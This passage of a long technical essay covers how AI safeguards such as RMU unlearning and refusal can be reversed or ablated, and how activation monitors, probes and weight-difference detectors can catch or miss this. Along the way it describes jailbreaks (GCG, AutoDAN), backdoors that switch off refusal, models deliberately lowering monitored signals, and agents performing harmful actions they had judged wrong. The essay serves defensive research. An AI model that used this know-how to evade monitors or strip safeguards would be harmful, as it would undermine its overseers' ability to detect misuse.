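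Arditi and Chughtai suggested that the remaining loss was deeper, perhaps because RMU had repurposed neurons that once carried useful knowledge to produce junk. Their early checks were inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues ran a more thorough version of the experiment and recovered the entire biology score. The experiment changed activations only while the model was running, so it could not have taught the model anything. The knowledge needed for at least the biology questions had therefore survived in the weights.

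This also explains why the probes failed, since RMU had swamped the activations with noise on the questions that mattered. Other methods seem to hide knowledge differently. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested various unlearning methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP. It found that the hidden knowledge mostly remained in the activations, but the final step that turns activations into words no longer responded to it.

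### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training instead of hiding it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter searched for suspicious terms and removed about 8–9% of the documents. A gentler filter passed some flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

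They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that also scrambles activations on dangerous text.

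O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with such a passage.

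Filtering pretraining data works better for precise facts than for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. It may also work for other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made protein models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others.

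Filtering cannot help a model that already exists. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to copy another model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same. A student that started from random weights also learned to copy the English-only model.

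All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The fresh student was about as slow as the model that had never been trained on Korean. The bilingual model's weights had kept something useful that its outputs no longer showed, so the student, which was trained only on those outputs, didn't pick it up.

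The method also worked in the more realistic case, where the student copied a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. In some tests, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Results were weaker when the original unlearning was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic. Because training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise mixed into its weights. At the strongest setting, this matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. Most of these experiments used very small models and artificial tasks, although the approach also made unlearning on WMDP more durable.

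The newest approach combines filtering with suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with only filtering needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU afterwards raised this only to 0.15 million, but adding suppression throughout training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone.

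Filtering withstood about 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the tests were very different. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, which probably improves quickly once the model picks up the vocabulary and style. After the longest training, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than a model with filtering alone, but no worse than one whose developers had filtered out individual medical words.

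### Where suppression ends and removal begins

Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the final weights and the answer share no information, in the mathematical sense. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that date before unlearning, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way.

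A practical way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had it, since a direct test would mean retraining the model in a world with different facts. If the unlearned model learns the subject faster, or if changing its activations brings the answers back, the knowledge was only suppressed. RMU clearly only suppresses knowledge. Distillation into a fresh model comes close to removing it in small experiments, and filtering the training data keeps out whatever the filter catches.

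Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models took longer to learn medicine than models that had only been kept away from it, so training must have added an obstacle that caused part of the delay. Łucki and colleagues found a model that still had the answers although nobody could read them from it. As with an extinguished fear, failing to bring the knowledge back is only weak evidence that it is gone.

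A successful probe needs to be compared with a probe on a model that never learned the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested image classifiers after they had unlearned one of ten kinds of object. With one method, the classifier never named the forgotten kind correctly, but a new probe on its activations did so 70% of the time. With another method, the probe was correct 46% of the time. A probe did about equally well on a classifier retrained without those images, because features learned from other objects were still useful, so the 46% is not evidence that the second method failed to remove the knowledge.

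The same applies to dangerous subjects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model might rebuild an unlearned ability from its remaining knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. Removing every hazardous fact might not prevent this.

### What a monitor would see

In an RMU model, the junk acts as a protective feature by appearing on dangerous questions and stopping the model from answering them. Reversing the unlearning suppresses the junk and lets the original computation proceed. Nobody appears to have run a monitor on the same model before and after such a reversal, so most of what follows is inference from how RMU works and from the measurements above.

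Suppose someone trains a probe on the unlearned model to recognise dangerous questions. The topic reading is 3 and the junk reading is 30 on these questions, and both are 0 on harmless ones. If the probe's weights are the differences between the two averages, as in the earlier example, they are 3 and 30, and a dangerous question scores 3 × 3 + 30 × 30 = 909. The alarm threshold is 454.5, halfway between this and the harmless score of 0. The probe appears to work well, but 900 of the 909 points come from the junk. If a reversal removes the junk and leaves the topic reading at 3, the same question scores only 9, so the probe raises no alarm even though the model can now answer.

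A probe trained on the original model would have had no junk to learn from. Its weights would be 3 for the topic and 0 for the junk, with a threshold of 4.5. A dangerous question would score 9 before and after the reversal, so the alarm would sound both times.

The example assumes that a probe can still read the topic after unlearning, which depends on the layer. Li and colleagues' version of RMU leaves every layer before the three it edits unchanged, so a probe there must give the same score as in the original model. The model also has to detect a dangerous topic in order to add junk to it, which suggests that the topic is still readable by the end of the edited layers. In later layers, the junk may obscure the topic.

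| Monitor | While unlearning works | After reversal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that learned the junk | sounds | probably silent | Removing the junk brought activations back towards normal |
| Topic probe before the edited layers | sounds | probably sounds | RMU does not change these layers, though further training might |
| Topic probe from the original model, after the edited layers | may be silent | probably sounds | The later activations again resembled the original model's |

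The last monitor may fail while the model can only produce gibberish on the subject, but it has the unusual advantage that it may start working again when the knowledge returns.

The closest experiment involved unlearning deceptive behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), researchers gave two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, each test item under two contrasting conditions and compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. At layer 8, the direction that separated the conditions changed little (cosine similarity of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1). At layer 56, the average reading for one condition along the original direction went from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1.

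After unlearning, a frozen probe at layer 8 would probably have kept working. A frozen probe at layer 56 that raised an alarm on high readings would probably have stopped raising it, although newly fitted probes could still tell the conditions apart at least 93% of the time. The paper did not test probes after a reversal of unlearning. If a reversal restored the original activations, a late-layer probe fitted to the unlearned model would no longer match them, and its readings would shift in the opposite direction.

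A topic probe must also keep working after whatever training reverses the unlearning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is encouraging because, according to its title, probes trained on a base model still work on models distilled from it, even when the internal representation has rotated. But the harm direction from Gemma 3's base model, as described earlier, worked poorly in the chat model. Brief training that undoes RMU probably changes a model much less than chat training does, so a topic probe has a better chance of working afterwards.

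Harmless traffic may not reveal that unlearning has been reversed. After refusal ablation, a host can notice that one reading is always zero. But RMU keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original, so a recipe question produces little junk even before a reversal. Deleting the junk direction outright would still leave a reading stuck at zero, but further training would not necessarily do so. In that case, the missing junk would show only on questions about the unlearned subject.

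A topic alarm, like the alarms on harm readings, goes off whether or not the safeguard is intact. It may also flag a student's harmless question about viruses. False alarms like this are easier to tolerate in a model whose legitimate uses don't involve the subject than in a general chatbot.

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information has no suppressed knowledge to recover. It can still acquire that information from a prompt or through long further training, and a topic probe could detect its use only if the model represents the subject clearly enough. The image classifiers suggest that a model can represent something it never learned to name, and a language model trained on ordinary biology probably has some representation of virology. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that little research has examined how a model that never learned something differs internally from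 one trained to suppress it.

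## What the cases share, and how to design monitors for a missing safeguard

In every case so far, a behaviour appeared while a signal that normally held it back was weak or absent. The table compares what a monitor could have detected. The first four cases involve no dangerous requests, so they have no harm reading.

| Case | What went quiet | Cause | What else became active | Harm reading | Monitor most likely to notice |
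|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Inhibition from the substantia nigra | Striatal cells | Striatal cells, then the colliculus | – | Recording of the nigra's steady firing |
| Return of fear | Extinction cells in the amygdala | A change of place | Fear cells in the amygdala | – | Recording of the fear cells |
| False answers in Claude | "Can't answer" features | Known-name features | Known-name features | – | Known-name features plus a sign of missing knowledge |
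| Default "No" in Gemma | Gates | Evidence features | Evidence features | – | Gates, on questions that normally get a "No" |
| Refusal ablation | Refusal direction | An edit to the model | Nothing necessarily | Mostly survives | Harm probe on the request's words, or a check for a reading stuck at zero |
| Soft wording | Refusal signal, which never rises | The user's wording | Nothing known | Low from the start | Monitor that reads the answer, or one trained on several wordings |
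| Training on bad advice | Assistant features | Fine-tuning | Persona features | Not measured | Persona features |
| Drift in conversation | Assistant persona | The user's messages | Another character | Not measured | Low reading on the Assistant Axis |
| Reversed unlearning | Junk | Further training or an edit | The original computation | Topic reading probably survives in early layers | Topic probe before the edited layers |

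Something else became active in seven of the nine cases, so harm without any rising signal may be fairly rare. But the rising signal was often one a builder would not have chosen to monitor. In Gemma, for example, the features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had no effect on the answer.

Refusal ablation and soft wording are the hardest cases for a monitor that looks for a rise in a signal. After ablation, the model usually still represents the request as harmful, so an early reading works. If the request is softly worded, the model may not represent it as harmful until it starts to answer, so a later reading has a better chance.

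The right monitor also depends on whether the cause affects the whole model or one conversation. Ablation and training change every conversation, so a host can look for them in overall statistics or with its own test prompts. These checks are of little use against a single user who words a request gently.

### Reading harm before refusal

A probe that detects harm before the model decides whether to refuse should keep working if only the refusal fails. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that such failures can be common in models that vary how much computation they spend on each token. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer, so a probe at that layer could have flagged them.

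Where in the prompt a monitor reads activations also matters. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used pairs of requests that differed in one key term, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one, a few layers and one token at a time, and checked whether the model refused. Across 40 pairs, the model refused most often when they copied middle-layer activations at the tokens just after the harmful term. Copying activations at the end of the prompt had a weaker effect.

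This helps against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters after a request. The string can suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it can't change the signal on earlier tokens because a language model processes text from left to right. A jailbreak that places text before the request can change the activations on the request itself.

Hu and colleagues built a detector that reads this earlier pattern. They trained it on ordinary safety data, excluding examples marked as jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, it caught more than 85% of GCG prompts and more than 97% of prompts from another automated attack, AutoDAN. They expect it to flag a much lower share of ordinary traffic.

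An upstream probe can also stop working after a routine update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models, then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Ranking accuracy fell by at least 5 percentage points in about 2% of the tests after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and in 43% after lightweight fine-tuning. Across all updates, the harm probes' recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 points. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still contained the information the probes needed.

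The probes that Duan called "refusal-compliance" monitors were the most stable, with a large drop in only 8% of tests. But they were trained on labels for whether a request was truly unsafe or only sounded unsafe, not whether the model refused it. Their stability therefore suggests that they can still detect unsafe requests, but it doesn't show that the model still refuses them.

### An alarm for a protective signal that falls

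The most direct way to detect a missing safeguard is to monitor the safeguard itself, but this requires a steady baseline of activity, like the constant firing of nigral cells. Refusal has no such baseline, because most requests don't call for it.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model's harm reading is high on 1% of the harmless requests (9,990) and 80% of the harmful ones (800). Of the requests with a high reading, the model fails to refuse 30% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. It never refuses a request with a low reading.

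The model then refuses 6,993 harmless requests and 720 harmful ones, or 7,713 in total. An alarm that sounds whenever the refusal signal is absent would go off for the other 992,287 requests. Only 280 of these are harmful, so about one alarm in 3,500 would be correct.

The assistant persona is a better candidate because it is normally active in every reply. Its normal level still depends on the subject and the language, so a monitor could predict the level from the user's message and flag readings well below it. For example, if a coding question normally gives a reading of 40 but gives 25 in a fine-tuned model, something in the model has probably changed.

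This correction would hide drift in a conversation, though. If emotional messages usually lower the reading to 20, a reading of 20 looks normal even when the model has started to encourage a user's isolation. To detect both problems, a host needs to compare the reading with a fixed minimum as well as with the prediction. Activation capping corrects low readings automatically instead of raising an alarm, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

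A builder also has to monitor the right safeguard. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the direction for recognising unanswerable questions with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Across 11 models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.087. A host would therefore learn very little from a monitor on the safety-refusal direction about whether the model still recognises unanswerable questions.

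### An alarm when the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse

Combining the two readings removes most of these false alarms. In the example, the alarm now sounds only when the harm reading is high and the refusal signal is absent, which happens for 2,997 harmless requests and 80 harmful ones. About 97% of the alarms are still false, so the host shouldn't block a user because of one alarm.

The total number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. If someone switches refusal off, the alarm sounds for every request with a high harm reading, which is 9,990 + 800 = 10,790 times in a million requests. Most alarms are still false, but there are 3.5 times as many. The host could notice the change within the first 10,000 requests, where the expected number of alarms would rise from about 31 to 108.

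The design fails when the harm reading falls too, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Situation | High harm reading, harmless requests | High harm reading, harmful requests | Combined alarms | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal works normally | 9,990 | 800 | 3,077 | 280 |
| Refusal is off | 9,990 | 800 | 10,790 | 1,000 |
| All harmful requests are softly worded | 9,990 | 0 | 2,997 | 1,000 |
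| Refusal is off and the harm reading is weaker | 2,847 | 230 | 3,077 | 1,000 |

When softly worded requests don't register as harmful, the model answers all 1,000 and none sets off an alarm, but the total falls by only 80. Chance alone would often cause a difference nearly that large, since the standard deviation of such a count is about √3,077, or 55.

In the last row, a change to the model has weakened both steps, but the total is exactly normal. A host that also counted refusals and high harm readings separately would still notice, because refusals would fall from 7,713 to zero and high harm readings from 10,790 to 3,077. Separate counts are much less useful against soft wording, which would lower refusals by 9% and high harm readings by 7%. An ordinary change in what people ask could also cause drops of that size.

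Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, built a combined alarm that checks for two active signals instead of one active and one absent. The first signal is the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The second is the difference between jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, which is related to words such as "sure" and seems to push the model to comply. The method needed only 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration and detected nine kinds of jailbreak across five models with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct).

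Requiring two active signals should reduce false alarms, but it would probably miss refusal ablation. A plain request to an ablated model contains no jailbreak, so there is nothing to trigger the second signal. An alarm for harm without refusal covers that case, but Zhang and colleagues' method may give more specific evidence of a deliberate attack.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The harm in each task became clear only when the agent combined facts from different pages. The agents carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions, and for 81–89% of those, they had answered "STOP" when asked separately whether to go ahead. An alarm that triggers when an agent recognises harm but does not refuse seems well suited to this failure.

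But an agent may recognise the harm only when someone asks. When the agents worked without written reasoning, they never mentioned the relevant fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. They also did poorly when judging the tasks separately, answering "STOP" on 62–73% of harmful tasks and 38–44% of closely matched harmless ones. *SEAM* measured what the agents wrote, so a harm reading taken from inside the model might do better or worse.

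### Regular test prompts that should trigger refusal

A host can also send the model requests it should refuse and check whether it refuses them. This avoids the base-rate problem, because the host already knows which requests are harmful. With 100 test prompts, a host could easily detect drops in the refusal rate as large as those Reblitz-Richardson caused in Qwen and Llama.

Detecting a smaller change in a model's refusal rate takes more prompts. If a model refuses each prompt with 90% probability, the number of refusals out of 100 has a standard deviation of 3, so a fall from 90 to 85 could easily be chance. With 324 prompts, the same fall of 5 percentage points would equal three standard deviations.

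The host should record the reply, the harm reading and the refusal signal for each test prompt. If refusals stop while the harm reading stays the same, the problem is probably in a step after the harm reading, and upstream monitors may still work. If the harm reading also falls, those monitors need checking too.

The prompts also need varied wording, since blunt requests alone would miss a change that affects only gently worded ones. The host should count safety refusals separately, because other kinds of refusal can survive ablation.

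Other safeguards need different tests. The host can detect reversed unlearning by asking questions about the unlearned subject and checking whether the model's accuracy has risen. It can detect emergent misalignment by asking open-ended questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data and reading the persona and assistant features.

Test prompts can't show what happens in a particular user's conversation. A model may also have a backdoor, which is hidden training that makes it misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, and test prompts will miss it unless one happens to contain the trigger. Someone who removes a model's refusals could hide the change from its host by restoring refusals on known test prompts, so the host should keep some test prompts private.

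Duan recommends rechecking activation monitors after any fine-tuning. That is also a good time to run the refusal tests, since fine-tuning can weaken the safeguard and the monitor at once.

### Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version

A provider that fine-tunes a model usually still has the original. It can run the same requests through both versions and look for protective signals that are weaker in the fine-tuned version. The original provides the missing baseline for how strong the refusal signal should be on each request. Running both models on all traffic would roughly double the cost, so a provider would probably compare them only on test prompts and a sample of real requests.

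The provider can also compare the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_new − W_original

The method then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which this difference most affects the activations, and keeps the top 20 for each of two weight matrices in every layer. While the model runs, the monitor tracks the highest and lowest similarity between the activations and each direction, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside this range. It can therefore detect unusual falls in similarity as well as rises, and it doesn't require examples of harmful requests.

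The monitor's false-positive rate falls as it processes more conversations. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the newest has a 1-in-n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit drops below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

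Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that switched off their usual refusals. It flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations in eight of nine setups, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. The monitor is designed to catch the first use of a backdoor and may miss later ones, because it widens its range after each alarm.

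The method also flagged 95% of questions about unlearned subjects in a model with circuit breaking and 91% in a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, but only 36% in a model unlearned with RMU. These alarms show that unlearning is working, not that it has been reversed. Comparing the unlearned model with a later version might reveal a reversal, but these tests did not include that comparison.

Refusal ablation should be easy to find in the weights. The usual edit removes the part of each weight matrix W that writes along the refusal direction r:

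W_new = W − r(rᵀW), so ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

This difference changes the activations only along r, so someone with both versions could recover the deleted direction without any labelled requests. The alarm on live activations might not go off, because the edited model's reading along r is always zero, which is probably within the normal range. A host would need to check whether the reading still varies.

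A comparison only reveals changes since the trusted version, so it can't find a weakness that was already there. Repairing a monitor after an update can also hide a change. Duan restored all 111 probes that needed repair by realigning the new model's activations with the old model's, which required no new labels. That makes sense for a harm probe, but if refusal readings have fallen from 5 to 1, rescaling them back to 5 may erase the evidence that refusal has weakened.

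### Checking that the model uses the signal

A probe can be accurate without reading anything that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a protective feature makes the model refuse, and a second feature responds to the same words but has no effect on the reply. A probe on the second feature predicts refusal perfectly while the model is intact. If someone deletes the protective feature, the probe's score stays high, so the safeguard still appears to work.

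The builder can test for this by deleting the direction that the probe reads and checking whether refusals stop. A useful second test is to add the direction to harmless requests and check whether refusals appear. This is weaker evidence on its own, because a large enough push along a direction can change a model's reply even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes an audit that makes both tests more rigorous by certifying each result statistically. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the audit found directions whose removal stopped nearly all refusals and directions whose addition made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. Each certificate took fewer than 1,000 queries, few enough that a developer could repeat the audit after an update.

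The audit counted a reply as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase. A deletion would therefore count as a success even if it only made the model write nonsense or phrase its refusals differently. A builder should also check that the edited model gives coherent answers. Resetting a feature to the value it would normally have, as in the Gemma experiments, is a less disruptive test because it keeps the activations closer to their usual range.

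These checks matter most for a monitor meant to show whether a safeguard works. A harm probe can be useful even if the model never uses the signal the probe reads. Ideally, that signal stays the same when refusal fails. The important test is to delete the refusal direction and measure how many harmful requests the probe still catches with its weights and threshold unchanged.

### What production probes read

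Google and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of probes designed for production. Kramár and colleagues describe the work behind Google's probes for Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | The user's input | The whole exchange, as the model writes |
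| Layers read | One middle layer | All layers |
| Type of harm | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Second check | A Gemini model, when the probe's score is uncertain | A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, when the probe's score is high |
| Main tests | Long inputs, long conversations and jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, attacks by human testers and real traffic |

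Neither team appears to have tested its probes on a model with a safeguard deliberately switched off. Some jailbreaks suppress safeguards, so the teams' jailbreak tests may have included such cases, but neither team measured whether a protective signal fell. The results show how well the probes handle certain attacks, but not how much their scores depend on whether the model is going to refuse.

Google's tests suggest that a probe on the input alone is vulnerable to indirect wording. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed only 2.4% of harmful requests modified with known jailbreaks, but 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. The researchers checked that these rewritten requests still drew harmful answers.

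Anthropic's probe has a better chance in such cases because it also reads the answer, where detailed instructions might register as harmful even if the request didn't. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one unusually high score doesn't trigger an alarm. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did worse when Cunningham and colleagues let it read fewer layers.

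Combining the probe with a separate text classifier improved the results further. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. This is more encouraging than Karne's finding that combining monitors barely helped. The findings may differ because Anthropic's monitors read the answers as well as the requests.

During a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 sent on and 500 flagged. A first check can therefore be useful despite many false alarms if the second one is accurate. In the earlier example, the alarm for harm without refusal would send only 3,077 requests to a second check, or 10,790 with refusal off, so it could be practical even though few of its alarms are correct.

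Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's system but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that the system resists people who can only write prompts, but it doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

Suppression could cause both systems to miss harm, because the second check runs only if the probe's score is high enough. Suppose the threshold for a second check is 5 and a harmful exchange normally scores 7. If the loss of a protective signal lowers the score to 4, the more compute-intensive classifier never receives the exchange, even if it would easily have recognised the harm.

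Sending a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the second classifier would help, but slowly. If 1,000 exchanges in a million are harmful and the probe misses all of them, a random 0.1% sample would contain about one of them. Test prompts would reveal a failure of the whole probe much sooner.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes newer probes but leaves open whether they are robust to models that try to evade monitoring. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that models can, when told to, partly lower the signals a monitor relies on, which is a different failure from losing a safeguard.

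### Testing monitors on requests the model answers

A monitor prevents harm only when it flags a request the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. Monitor A flags only those 90, while monitor B flags 40 of them and 8 of the 10 that the model answers. A has much higher recall (90% against 48%), but it prevents no harmful answers, while B prevents eight.

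Few evaluations report detection rates separately for attacks that succeed and attacks that fail, which makes some good results hard to interpret. In tests by Hu and colleagues, 88% of the GCG attacks against Llama failed even with no detector in place, so a detector could catch more than 85% of the attacks without catching any that worked. The AutoDAN result is more convincing because that attack succeeded about 97% of the time against Mistral, another model they tested. A detector that caught over 97% of those prompts must have caught nearly all the successful ones.

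At a false-positive rate of 1%, the active monitoring method in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) detected 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The method is designed to find attacks that work, so missing failed attempts matters less. Karne's seven monitors, by contrast, did worse on the requests that the model answered.

The false-positive rate also matters. Llorente-Saguer tested a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier that ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 94% of the time, but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its ranking accuracy alone would greatly overstate its usefulness in a busy service.

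Testing a monitor only on requests that an intact model answers leaves out the failure the monitor is meant to catch. If someone switches refusal off, the model answers all 100 requests in the example. Monitor A would then prevent 90 harmful answers and monitor B only 48, if their scores stay the same. But if A works by reading the refusal signal, its scores fall along with the refusals and it may catch none.

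A developer can find out whether a monitor still works without a safeguard by testing it twice, once on the intact model and once on a private copy with refusal ablated. The monitor's weights and threshold should stay the same in both tests, but the developer should check again which requests the model answers. The same approach works for copies with weakened assistant features or reversed unlearning. Testing the effect of soft wording doesn't require an edited copy, but the developer should include several versions of each request, along with harmless requests in the same styles to measure false alarms.
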